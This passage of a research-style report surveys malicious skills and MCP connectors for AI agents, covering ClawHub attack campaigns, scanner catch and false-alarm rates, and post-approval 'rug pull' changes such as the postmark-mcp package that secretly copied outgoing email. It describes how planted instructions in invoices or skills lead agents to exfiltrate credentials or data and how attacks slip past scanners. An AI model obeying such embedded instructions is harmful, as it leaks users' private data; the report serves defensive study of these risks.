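In other collections, a few accounts also published most of the malicious packages. Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history, all from 12 accounts, two of which uploaded 1,067 of them. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing sites. Two accounts had published 81% of these skills, and 86.3% of the skills used the fake-prerequisite lure.

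Counts differ even for a single account. VirusTotal attributed 314 malicious skills to the most active uploader, Bitdefender 354 and Antiy 677. For the second most active, Bitdefender counted 199 and Antiy 390. Some of the difference arose because both accounts were still uploading in early February. But Antiy's figure is almost double Bitdefender's in both cases, so Antiy may have counted each version of a skill as a separate package. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted it again if someone republished it under a new name or account.

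The number of malicious listings is more useful for judging the risk to a user on a given day. Someone looking for a YouTube tool on 1 February had dozens of fakes to avoid, even though the same people had made them all. The number of campaigns is more useful for predicting next month's rate, because one attacker with an upload script can double the number of malicious listings overnight. Bitdefender saw one account submit a new malicious skill every few minutes. It also suspects that attackers had taken over several legitimate GitHub accounts, including one from 2016 that published both clean and malicious skills, so an account's age is weak evidence that its skills are safe.

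This concentration also limits what anyone can learn about attackers' methods. Guo and colleagues found almost no prompt injection in their 703 skills, whereas Beurer-Kellner and colleagues detected it in 91% of their confirmed cases. Both collections date from the same wave of attacks, so the difference probably comes from how each defines prompt injection. Snyk's category covers any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose, which could easily include a demand to install a fake helper.

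### Benign skills with dangerous access

All of these rates measure malice. Exposure is a separate matter, and Pandey and colleagues measured both on the same skills.

The team took 3,947 skills from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub, leaving out the most popular ones, which already get scrutiny, and those that nobody uses. A language model read every file in each skill. The scanner then gave each skill one score for threat, meaning evidence of malicious intent, and another for exposure on a scale from zero to ten. The team also ran nearly every skill in a sandbox.

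The scanner classified 206 skills as malicious and 132 as suspicious, together 5.4%. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly tools for attacking computer systems. Security testers have legitimate uses for such tools, so whether a marketplace should list them is a policy question. Without these tools, the threat rate would be roughly 4%.

High exposure was much more common:

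| Verdict | Low exposure | Medium | High | Critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3,658 | 1,007 | 745 | 561 | 5,971 |
| Suspicious or malicious | 0 | 23 | 127 | 188 | 338 |

The two highest levels contain 1,306 benign skills and 315 flagged ones. A marketplace that removed every flagged skill would still have four in five of its most exposed skills.

An invoice skill could easily be among them. Suppose it reads the mailbox password from a settings file, runs a script on the attachments and looks up exchange rates online. Each step serves the task and the skill's author is honest, but an attacker who puts an instruction in one of the invoices could use all of that access. Half of the skills in the sample contained evidence that they could run commands on the computer, and 13% that they could access passwords or keys. The researchers found all three parts of Willison's lethal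 trifecta in 628 skills.

Exposure also rose with popularity on both marketplaces, presumably because skills that do more attract more users. The share of ClawHub skills with a notable risk was 62.4% among the least downloaded and 69.6% among the most downloaded. Threats did not vary consistently with popularity, so a high download count is not evidence of safety on either measure.

The reliability of these numbers depends on the scanner, which no outsider has evaluated. The researchers read 140 skills rated benign in full and found no missed threats, so they conclude that at most about 2.1% of the skills rated benign are malicious. That would still allow for some 125 malicious skills among the 5,971 rated benign, which is a lot compared with the 338 flagged as malicious. They had not finished checking the flagged skills for false alarms. When they rescanned 89 skills, 84% got the same verdict.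 The 5.4% figure is therefore rough. The fourfold gap between 1,306 and 315 could persist despite considerable error in the verdicts, but it also depends on Metano Labs' threshold for high exposure, which is seven out of ten.

A programming mistake can make exposure easier to exploit. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, searched all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 for such mistakes rather than for malice. They confirmed by hand that 315 skills, about 0.65%, could let text from the agent run as a command on the computer. Under a looser definition, many more skills were vulnerable. Among skills whose outside software components the team could check, 49.6% relied on a version with a publicly known vulnerability, but the agent's input could reach the vulnerable part in only 3.0% of those.

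### What authors declare

The skill format has a field where authors can list tools, which works as advance approval. In at least one major agent, the agent uses listed tools without asking first and can still use every other tool. Users therefore can't judge their exposure from this list the way they can from a phone app's list of permissions.

Few authors fill in the field. Pandey and colleagues found a declaration in 770 of the 6,061 skills whose header they could read, or 12.7%. They compared these declarations with what each skill's files could do:

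- 59% left out something the skill could do.
- 39% listed something it did not need.
- 22% matched.

(The shares add up to more than 100% because 157 skills made both kinds of error.)

Most omissions involved running commands or contacting the internet. For example, an invoice skill might declare only that it reads files, although its script also goes online. This misleads reviewers, but the agent will still ask for confirmation before using undeclared tools. Declaring too many tools does more direct damage because it switches off confirmation for tools the skill doesn't need. Authors cannot accurately declare access to passwords or keys because the format has no checkable way to express it.

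Studies of phone apps and browser extensions found the opposite, with developers requesting more permissions than they needed. The researchers attribute the difference to enforcement. Phone app developers have a reason to request many permissions because an app can't use one it hasn't requested, while a skill's author loses nothing by leaving the permissions field empty.

Authors on ClawHub were nearly twice as likely as those on skillsmp to declare anything (17.7% against 9.9%), but 88% of ClawHub's declarations were understated, compared with 31% on skillsmp. Simply making the field compulsory might therefore produce a lot of wrong declarations.

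### Which marketplace is safer?

Whether ClawHub or skillsmp looks more harmful depends on the measure. Pandey and colleagues found a notable risk in 65.6% of ClawHub's skills and 39.0% of skillsmp's, but signs of a threat in only 3.6% of ClawHub's and 6.6% of skillsmp's.

They decline to rank the two, with good reason. ClawHub's threat rate changed from 6.3% when they added another 1,500 skills to the sample. The difference in risk may come largely from what people publish, because a skill that only offers writing advice has almost no exposure. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44.1% of ClawHub's skills and in at most 15.7% of those from their other sources, which did not include skillsmp.

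None of these rates covers MCP servers or the reviewed directories that Anthropic and OpenAI run. Liu and colleagues explicitly left out MCP servers and official collections. MCP servers would be harder to survey this way because outsiders can't read the code of remote ones. These studies also offer no way to work out how much safer a reviewed listing is than an open one, which is what a cautious user would most like to know.

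The nearest substitutes are poor. SkillsDirectory, which moderates submissions, flagged 6% of its skills, compared with 46.8% on ClawHub, but the two use different scanners. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh, but popular skills are a weak guide to the rest. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier survey of OpenAI's GPT Store, which offered customised versions of ChatGPT. The survey found policy violations in 2,051 of 755,297 GPTs (0.27%), but those violations included harmful content as well as privacy leaks, and GPTs had no access to the user's computer.

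### Listings are not victims

A malicious listing can cause harm only after someone installs it. If it uses the fake-prerequisite lure, the user or the agent must then also install the helper program.

Antiy comes closest to measuring the damage. On 5 February, 60 malicious packages from one account were still available, with 14,285 downloads between them. Not every download represents a victim, because security researchers and automated scanners download skills too, and some people will have balked at the extra installation step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that publishers can inflate the figures. Bitdefender reports hundreds of cases of OpenClaw in corporate environments, but these are detections of the agent itself, not of infections.

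The number of people who lost passwords or money could therefore be far below 14,285. It could also be higher, because those 60 packages were only about 5% of the malicious ones Antiy counted.

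## How well do scanners and reviewers find harmful extensions?

In tests published in 2026, the best scanners caught more than 90% of malicious skills, but they flagged between 5% and 23% of harmless ones. Since harmless skills far outnumber malicious ones in most marketplaces, a large share of the warnings would be false. Reviewers can sort the correct warnings from the false ones, but they work slowly and often disagree.

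### What each method inspects

Suppose an invoice skill contains instructions for users to install a "PDF component" that is really malware, and for the agent to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address.

A malware scan compares files and web addresses with records of known threats. VirusTotal, which uses about 70 antivirus engines, might recognise the PDF component if the skill included a copy, or if the download address already had a bad reputation. It would probably miss the instruction to send invoices, because the instruction is written in plain English and wouldn't match a record of known malware.

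A pattern scan applies fixed rules to text and code to find patterns such as a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. It is quick and cheap to run, but it doesn't check what an action is for. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested six scanners in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and describe one that wrongly flagged an ordinary JavaScript function as code that runs other code.

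A language model can read the instructions and code together and judge whether they fit the skill's stated purpose. For example, it might notice that a skill for adding up invoices doesn't need to send copies elsewhere. This helps most when an attacker spreads the harmful steps over several files. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for fixing remote access in which each step looks like normal troubleshooting. Its instructions tell the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, a settings file adds the user's Amazon cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it.

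Human review can mean two quite different things. The functional tests that Anthropic and OpenAI run would not reveal the copied invoices. An analyst who reads the files does roughly what the language model does, but can also follow a suspicious link to see what it downloads. (Running the extension in a sandbox is a further method.)

### ClawHub's scanners rarely agree

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners, VirusTotal, a pattern scan and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, on 67,453 ClawHub skills as they stood on 31 May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of all those scanned.

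The 81.9% mostly reflects how often SkillSpector flags skills. It flagged 48.7% of all skills, compared with about 8% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for the pattern scan, and it accounts for 26,527 of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged. All three scanners flagged 0.69% of skills. That is more than the 0.25% or so expected if they had flagged skills independently, but far below the maximum possible overlap of 6.6%, the share flagged by the pattern scan.

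Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things, as a comparison with ClawHub's final verdicts shows:

| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by the pattern scan | Flagged by SkillSpector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% |

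Malware is usually in a skill's bundled files, which antivirus engines scan. When a skill has too much access, or does something its description doesn't mention, the evidence is in its instructions and permissions. Koc and colleagues give the example of a skill for controlling Roku television devices, which ClawHub rated suspicious. The skill is genuine and was published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, but it can also take commands through the messaging service Telegram without clear access control, and its description doesn't properly disclose this.

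SkillSpector's flags therefore measure exposure more than malice. A tool that copies meeting notes to the user's computer scored 100 on SkillSpector, against an average of 22 for skills with a clean verdict. ClawHub still rated the tool clean because it openly describes what it does.

The table cannot show which scanner is right. The language model that gives the verdicts sees the scanners' results first, so VirusTotal's 72.8% could partly reflect the model's reliance on VirusTotal's results. The researchers were also describing their own organisations' marketplace and scanner. They acknowledge that the verdicts are not established facts and propose human review of the disputed skills as the next step.

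*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two annotators labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They flagged any skill with a definite problem that a person should look at, whether or not it was malicious. By that standard, the language-model scanner caught 61.1% of the skills that deserved a flag, VirusTotal 25.1% and the pattern scan 21.7%. The annotators would still have flagged 24.2% of the skills that all three scanners passed.

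A clean result from all three scanners was therefore weak evidence that a skill needed no further review. But the 180 skills came from a pool of only 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, so the percentages may not hold for the whole marketplace.

### Tests with known answers

To measure a scanner's error rate properly, researchers need skills already known to be malicious or benign. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. Of the malicious ones, 703 came from real marketplaces, and the researchers generated 3,214 with a language model modified not to refuse harmful requests. They ran each generated skill in a sandbox and kept it only if there was evidence of the intended attack. The benign skills were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub that had passed its security screening.

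The team tested nine scanners in 12 configurations. The four below include the three with the best overall scores:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Attacks in code caught | Attacks in instructions caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, rules and language model | 98.4% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, rules and language model | 92.7% | 96.5% | 83.1% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's A.I.G, language model | 86.6% | 99.2% | 74.8% | 15.5% |
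| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 46.9% | 18.7% | 9.6% |

Most scanners did worse on malicious instructions than on malicious code. A.I.G and Cisco's scanner with a language model each caught only about a third of the skills that plant false or biased content in the agent's answers. These attacks are hard to recognise because legitimate skills also contain instructions about what role the agent should play and how it should write its answers.

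The exception is the scanner from Sentry, a software-monitoring company. *MalSkillBench* reports in its abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection, but in the detailed results Sentry's scanner scores 97.6% on attacks in instructions. That score may overstate the scanner's ability. Guo and colleagues kept generated instruction attacks even if the test agent noticed and refused them, so the set includes attacks that were obvious to a language model.

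The rankings change a great deal if only the 703 real skills are counted. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the full set but 87.9% of the real skills, which moves it from near the bottom to near the top. A.I.G fell from 86.6% to 74.0%. Most of the real skills delivered malware through a fake prerequisite, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware-delivery skills. It caught only three of the 33 real skills that stole credentials in other ways. VirusTotal would therefore do well against a repeat of the February campaign on ClawHub but badly against an attacker who just wrote harmful instructions.

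The labels used to score scanners are also uncertain. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703 real skills and judged 148 of the remaining 193 malicious. They also re-examined the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious in their January survey. They judged 95 malicious and 34 benign, and put the other 28 in between because the intent was unclear or the skill was risky but not deceptive. Counting only the 95 judged malicious would lower the survey's rate of malicious skills from 0.16% to about 0.10%.

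### One scanner, many scores

A scanner's results also depend on its settings and on the test. Skill Scanner, from the networking company Cisco, appears in at least six studies. It caught 96% of malicious skills in Wang and colleagues' test but 6.5% in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a different test set from *MalSkillBench*. It flagged more than half of the benign skills in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) but none of the 13 in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026).

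| Study | Language model used? | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | No (local mode) | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| Etteib and colleagues | No, apparently | 15% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | No | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | No | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | No | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Yes, a small one | 85% | 67% |
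| Guo and colleagues | Yes | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes (best of three) | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | 96% | 23% |

Part of the variation comes from what counts as a detection. *The Devil Wears Markdown* judged each skill by its number of alerts, while Yang and colleagues counted a skill as blocked only if at least one finding was rated high or critical. The choice of skills also affects the results. Etteib and colleagues drew their skills from those a language model had already flagged, which favours their own detector.

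Adding a language model usually raises the catch rate, but a more capable model isn't always better. In Yang and colleagues' study, skill-vetter, a community-made skill that guides a coding agent through a security review, had the best overall result. With a small open model, Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it caught slightly more malicious skills (94.6%) but flagged 30.8% of benign ones.

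The study also covers the scanners that ClawHub uses. With GPT-5.4, SkillSpector caught 94.2% of malicious skills and flagged 22.2% of benign ones, while A.I.G caught 86.1% and flagged 8.5%. ClawHub's own pattern scan never flagged a benign skill, but it caught only 7.4% of malicious ones.

Yang and colleagues looked for the causes of the errors, and more than a third of the false findings they examined concerned access to passwords, keys or settings. For example, a scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, because it sent its access key to the ClawCall service that had issued the key. Such services normally use the key to check who is sending a request.

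In 324 of A.I.G's 412 misses across three models, the model detected the harmful behaviour but then classed it as harmless or outside its task. The same happened in 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses. Some of these errors can be fixed. After the researchers rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address them, its overall score improved in eight of nine tests.

Scanning did even worse on MCP servers. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of Cisco's separate scanner for MCP servers, which inspects only the list of tools that a server advertises. It flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the others, so its warnings were essentially no help in telling them apart. It missed reworded injections and could not detect changes to a server's code that left the tool list unchanged.

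### How many warnings are correct?

Sentry's scanner in its full mode has the best overall score in *MalSkillBench*. It caught 3,880 of 3,944 malicious skills (98.4%) and wrongly flagged 937 of 4,000 benign ones (23.4%). If a marketplace scanned 100,000 skills and 0.16% were malicious, the rate Liu and colleagues reported, the scanner would catch about 157 of the 160 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 23,400 benign ones, assuming it performed as it did in the benchmark.

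- There are 160 malicious skills, and the scanner catches about 157.
- There are 99,840 benign skills, and it flags about 23,390 of them.
- Of some 23,540 flags, 157 are correct. That is 0.7%, or one in 150.

If 12% of the skills are malicious, as Koi found on ClawHub during the February campaign, the scanner catches about 11,800 of the 12,000 malicious skills and flags about 20,600 of the 88,000 benign ones. That makes 36% of its flags correct, a higher share than before only because more of the skills are malicious.

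In general, let p be the share of skills that are malicious, r the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches, and f the share of benign skills that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is then

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

When malicious skills are rare, this is roughly pr/f. Sentry's r is already 98.4%, so catching every last malicious skill would barely change the result, while halving f would almost double it. A marketplace with few malicious skills should therefore care a lot about false alarms when it chooses a scanner:

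| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | Correct flags at 0.16% malicious | Correct flags at 12% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% | 36% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 67% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% | 97% |

The skill-vetter figures come from Yang and colleagues' test set and the others from *MalSkillBench*, so the comparison is rough. VirusTotal's row is also too favourable. The benign skills had all passed ClawHub's screening, which included VirusTotal, so few were left for it to flag by mistake.

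Requiring several scanners to agree reduces false alarms but misses many more malicious skills. Guo and colleagues took two of the best scanners and counted a skill as malicious only if two other security tools also flagged it. False alarms fell to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but the catch rate dropped to about 36%. The opposite rule is to block a skill if any check fails. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, uses such a rule in the first stage of its audit. More than 90% of ClawHub's popular skills failed the audit, so the result does little to help a user choose which one to install.

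Users of ClawHub already see many warnings. In the ClawHub audit reports that Yang and colleagues collected, SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills. Many people will presumably learn to ignore advice that rules out almost half of the marketplace.

A clean result can be much more informative than a warning. In the 12% example, Sentry's scanner would pass about 67,600 skills, of which about 195 (0.3%) would be malicious, compared with 12% before scanning. This assumes that new attacks resemble those in the test, but attackers can adapt their extensions to get past a known scanner.

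### From the benchmark to live marketplaces

A detector's false-alarm rate may be lower across a whole marketplace than on a benchmark. Wang and colleagues built a detector that extracts sensitive operations from every file in a skill, traces how data moves between them, and has a language model judge the result. On their own test of 200 skills, it caught 92% of the malicious ones and flagged 5% of the benign ones. They then ran it on 150,108 skills from seven marketplaces. A 5% false-alarm rate would have produced about 7,500 false alarms, but the detector flagged only 620 skills. Manual review confirmed that 400 of these (65%) were malicious.

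The benign skills in their test were popular ones, which tend to do more and therefore look riskier. *MalSkillBench* also used popular skills, so Sentry's 23.4% could be lower on a more typical sample. The worked example illustrates how the rarity of malicious skills affects a scanner's warnings, but nobody has measured Sentry's scanner on a whole marketplace. Nobody knows how many of the 149,488 skills that Wang and colleagues' detector passed were malicious, either.

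Of the 400 confirmed skills, 262 came from three marketplaces that already had security checks: 230 from ClawHub, 25 from Skills Directory and seven from skills.sh. According to Wang and colleagues, nobody had disclosed them before. The marketplaces had not yet confirmed the findings when the researchers published. ClawHub's total may include skills that users could no longer install, because the researchers took some skills from an archive of the site. Even so, the result suggests these checks let through many malicious skills in early 2026. ClawHub has changed its scanners since then.

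### What human reviewers add

Human reviewers are most useful for flags that depend on context. Many of Wang and colleagues' 220 false alarms were legitimate skills that downloaded an installer or sent a password to an outside service. To tell these from attacks, a reviewer often has to inspect the installer's contents, which the skill's own files don't show.

However, reviewers do not always agree on whether an extension is harmful. Etteib and colleagues scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, and two of the researchers then independently read 359 flagged skills in full. They judged 131 malicious and 27 harmless, and classed another 80 as openly offensive tools of the kind security testers use. They could not agree on the remaining 121, about a third of the skills they read.

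The researchers report that 83% of their detector's flags were correct, excluding disputed skills and offensive tools. If those were all included and counted as not malicious, the figure would be 36%. The gap depends on how people classify these cases, so a better scanner would not necessarily close it.

Scanning is cheap. Etteib and colleagues spent an estimated $34 on the language model that judged all 134,934 skills. They kept the cost down by having a very small model pick out five passages from each skill for the larger model to judge. In Yang and colleagues' tests, scanners that used a language model took between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes per skill and cost between $0.0004 and $0.55. The more expensive scans were not more accurate. At those rates, scanning 100,000 skills would cost between $40 and about $55,000.

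Human time is much more expensive. None of these studies reports how long a review took. If each skill took ten minutes, reviewing the 23,540 flags in the 0.16% example would take about 3,900 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, to find 157 malicious skills. Reviewing Wang and colleagues' 620 flags would take about 100 hours to find 400. Whether a marketplace can afford human review therefore depends largely on how many false alarms its scanner produces.

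Some detectors are designed to work with human reviewers. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes one that scores a skill's instructions and sends those with high scores to a reviewer. The detector does not inspect bundled scripts, so an attack that exists only in the code needs a separate check.

Marketplaces can't count on users to review extensions. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.9% of ClawHub's listings in June 2026 had no stars or comments. Even a star is weak evidence of review, since people can give one without opening the files.

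### Nobody publishes an error rate

None of the four systems (the MCP Registry, Anthropic's directory, OpenAI's directory and ClawHub) appears to publish an error rate for its admission checks. To calculate one, an operator would need people to examine random samples of both approved and rejected extensions. Checking only the rejected ones would reveal safe extensions that were wrongly blocked, but not harmful ones that were approved.

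With their study of ClawHub, Koc and colleagues released the verdicts and scanner results for all 67,453 skills, so outsiders can at least see where the scanners disagree. But the first release omits the human labels for the skills that people had independently verified as malicious.

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have released nothing comparable. An outside researcher could not easily measure how often the companies' reviewers approve harmful connectors, because that would require submitting harmful connectors to a live directory.

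## What happens when an approved extension changes?

A reviewer can check only the extension that exists on the day of the review. Suppose a reviewer approves the invoice connector when it can only search the mailbox, and a week later the developer adds a `delete_email` tool. The connector keeps its checkmark, although nobody has reviewed the new tool. Anthropic warns users that developers can change a connector's tools after the review, even if the connector is Verified.

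A post-approval change is any change in an extension's tools, instructions, permissions or behaviour after its review. Most are harmless, and many are improvements. Security researchers call a malicious change a "rug pull". *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing MCP tools, defines this as a provider altering a tool for the worse after the user has consented to it.

### What can change

For the invoice connector, the possible changes include:

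- Tool list: the developer adds `delete_email`.
- Descriptions: new wording tells the model to call `search_email` in every conversation, where the old wording limited it to questions about invoices.
- Inputs: `send_email` starts to require the user's phone number.
- Permission scopes: the connector requests permission to delete mail as well as read it.
- Server instructions: the server starts giving the model general guidance that applies beyond any single tool.
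- Endpoint: the connector moves to a different web address, perhaps on machines in another country.
- Dependencies: the outside software components that the server relies on release new versions.
- Code: the server starts keeping a copy of every invoice, while its tool list and descriptions stay the same.

Users are more likely to notice a new scope than a new tool. A new scope normally sends the user back to the sign-in page, because the existing token covers only what the user approved before. A new tool may not need a new scope. If the user originally granted full access to the mailbox, a new `delete_email` tool can work as soon as the application loads it.

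Ordinary development produces the same kinds of change as an attack. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined successive versions of 515 MCP servers and found that developers routinely add, remove and replace tools, and reword descriptions. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) traced the histories of 3,159 skills and found that 60% of those that their maintainers revised ended up longer. A change is therefore a reason to review the extension again, but weak evidence of bad intent.

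An attacker can also spread a harmful change over many small updates. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a tool that turns malicious in steps too small to raise an alarm. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one could approve every step. Comparing each version with the one that first passed review would make the overall change easier to see.

### How often connectors change

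PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports the largest count of changes for the two reviewed directories. PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026, and 931 (37%) changed in some way. The company sells monitoring of AI vendors and connectors, so it benefits if customers worry about such changes.

| Change | Count |
|---|---|
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 |
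| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed their inputs | 664 |
| Connectors that began giving the model general instructions | 283 |
| New permission scopes | 86 |
| Connectors that changed endpoint | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained a tool that writes | 21 |
| Tools reclassified from read-only to writing | 12 |

Dropbox's connector went from eight tools to 24 in this period. The number that could change data rose from three to ten, four of which were marked as destructive. An organisation that approved the connector in May was using quite a different one by July.

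The 21 read-only connectors are under 1% of the total, but their exposure probably rose the most. A read-only mailbox connector already exposes an agent to both private data and text written by strangers. If it gains a tool that sends email, it has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

PromptArmor does not report that any of these changes was malicious, and most look like ordinary product updates. Slack, for example, added tools for creating channels and editing messages. Some of the counts also reflect changes by the platforms. The 283 connectors began giving the model instructions after ChatGPT introduced a field for them, and a tool reclassified as a write tool may have been mislabeled before.

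One change every nine minutes is less alarming than it sounds, because it amounts to about 6,700 changes in six weeks, or fewer than three per connector. Datadog's connectors alone account for 310 of the changes, and 63% of connectors had none. The remaining 37% may understate the share of established connectors that changed, though. ChatGPT's catalogue nearly doubled between early May and the end of June, so PromptArmor must have watched many connectors for only part of the period.

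The study also does not show how many of the changes the platforms had checked. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the developer jbrodriguez asked why an edited tool description had not appeared in ChatGPT. According to the reply, ChatGPT used a reviewed snapshot, and any change to a tool needed a new version and another review. If OpenAI applied that rule throughout the study, its reviewers had approved the ChatGPT tool changes that PromptArmor counted.

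Two studies of the official MCP Registry suggest that changes are concentrated in a minority of servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the versions of 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, package or endpoint, or about 21% of all 21,643 servers in the registry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the registry for 89 days and found that about three-quarters of the entries did not change in that time, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

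Kraishan also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host but kept the same name. Kraishan is confident that most were routine migrations, but the registry cannot distinguish a migration from a takeover. The registry also does not record tool definitions, so neither study could detect changes to the tools themselves.

PromptArmor suggests using a connector's past changes to estimate its future risk. Bharti tested a similar idea on registry descriptions, and it worked poorly. Descriptions that had been rewritten before were almost five times as likely to be rewritten again, but only 5% of servers had a previous rewrite. Re-checking the 5% of servers that had changed most would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends re-checking an entry whenever its text changes and periodically re-checking the whole catalogue to catch the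 rest.

### The postmark-mcp package

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as password resets and receipts. In September 2025 a developer copied the code of Postmark's official MCP server from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. According to Koi, which discovered the theft, the package worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled.

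An agent using the package would have had no sign of the change, because its emails arrived and the tool reported success. Koi's software flagged the change in behaviour, and Koi asked the developer for an explanation. The developer did not reply but deleted the package from npm, which left existing installations in place. Koi published its findings on 25 September.

Postmark says it had no involvement and had never published its server on npm, so the package that turned harmful was an impostor from the start. *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), by Semgrep, another company that sells security products, points out that anyone who used the genuine version from GitHub was safe. A review of the code in the first 15 versions would have found no theft, but a check on the publisher's identity could have exposed the impostor early.

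Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, but it did not count any actual emails, so the damage is uncertain. The estimate assumes that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and that each of those represented an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day.

Accounts also differ on how long users had trusted the package. Koi writes that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later, and that the package had 1,643 downloads in total. If those dates are right, the developer published all 15 clean versions within about two days, so the high version number was probably almost no evidence of a long track record, though it can look like one.

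### What the directories do about changes

OpenAI now scans the MCP servers behind its public plugins every day. An update goes through these steps:

1. The developer changes the tools on the server, and can request a scan immediately instead of waiting for the daily one.
2. OpenAI fetches the new tool definitions and runs automated checks on each changed tool separately.
3. Changes that pass go live without any action by the developer. If the developer has removed a tool, it disappears after the scan.
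4. OpenAI holds any change that the checks flag. A new tool stays unavailable, and an existing tool keeps its approved definition.
5. The developer fixes the problem and requests another scan, or appeals to the review team.

This process is faster than the earlier one, which required a new review for every tool change. In *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer reports waiting about two weeks for approval. But under the faster process, a person may never look at a change that passes the automated checks. Changes to a plugin's skills still require a new upload with its own checks and review.

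ChatGPT has stricter rules for custom servers that companies add themselves. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT stores a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and their inputs when an administrator approves the connection. If the developer later changes a tool, the company keeps the old definition until an administrator refreshes the list, reviews the differences and publishes the update. New tools are off by default.

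Nobody tells the administrator that an update is waiting. If the live server no longer matches the snapshot, calls can fail, and the error message does not suggest an update. Administrators may therefore learn about changes from colleagues whose tools have stopped working. An administrator under pressure to get the invoices moving again could easily approve the differences without reading them.

Anthropic lets developers change a connector's tools on the server without resubmitting anything. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said that there was no scheduled re-review and that Claude picked up new tools on the next connection. The Anthropic documentation that replaced it does not mention re-review.

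Anthropic says a reviewer must approve changes to the description and tool names shown in a connector's directory entry. A developer can add a `delete_email` tool to the server immediately, but needs approval to list it in the directory. Claude asks the user before running a tool marked as destructive, which gives some protection if the developer marked the tool correctly.

Anthropic's rules for plugins are stricter. Each new version goes through the same validation and security scan as the first submission. If a version fails, or Anthropic holds it for a reviewer, the last published version stays in the directory.

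According to Anthropic's *Connectors directory*, if a provider changes a connector's address in its listing, existing users stay connected to the old address. To switch, they must remove the connector, add it again and sign in. This prevents a listing edit from silently redirecting their data, but a developer can still point the old address to a different machine.

The table compares what happens when a developer changes a connector's tools after approval:

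| Change by the developer | OpenAI's public directory | Custom server in a ChatGPT workspace | Connector in Anthropic's directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a tool | Available after it passes the checks | Off until an administrator enables it | Available on the next connection (July 2026) |
| Rewords a tool description | Old wording stays until the new wording passes | Old wording stays until an administrator publishes the update | New wording applies on the next connection (July 2026) |
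| Changes only the code on the server | Takes effect immediately | Takes effect immediately | Takes effect immediately |

### A frozen definition on a changed server

A developer can still change what a tool does after its definition is frozen, because the code runs on the developer's machine. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread, the tool list locks at submission, but calls still go to the live server.

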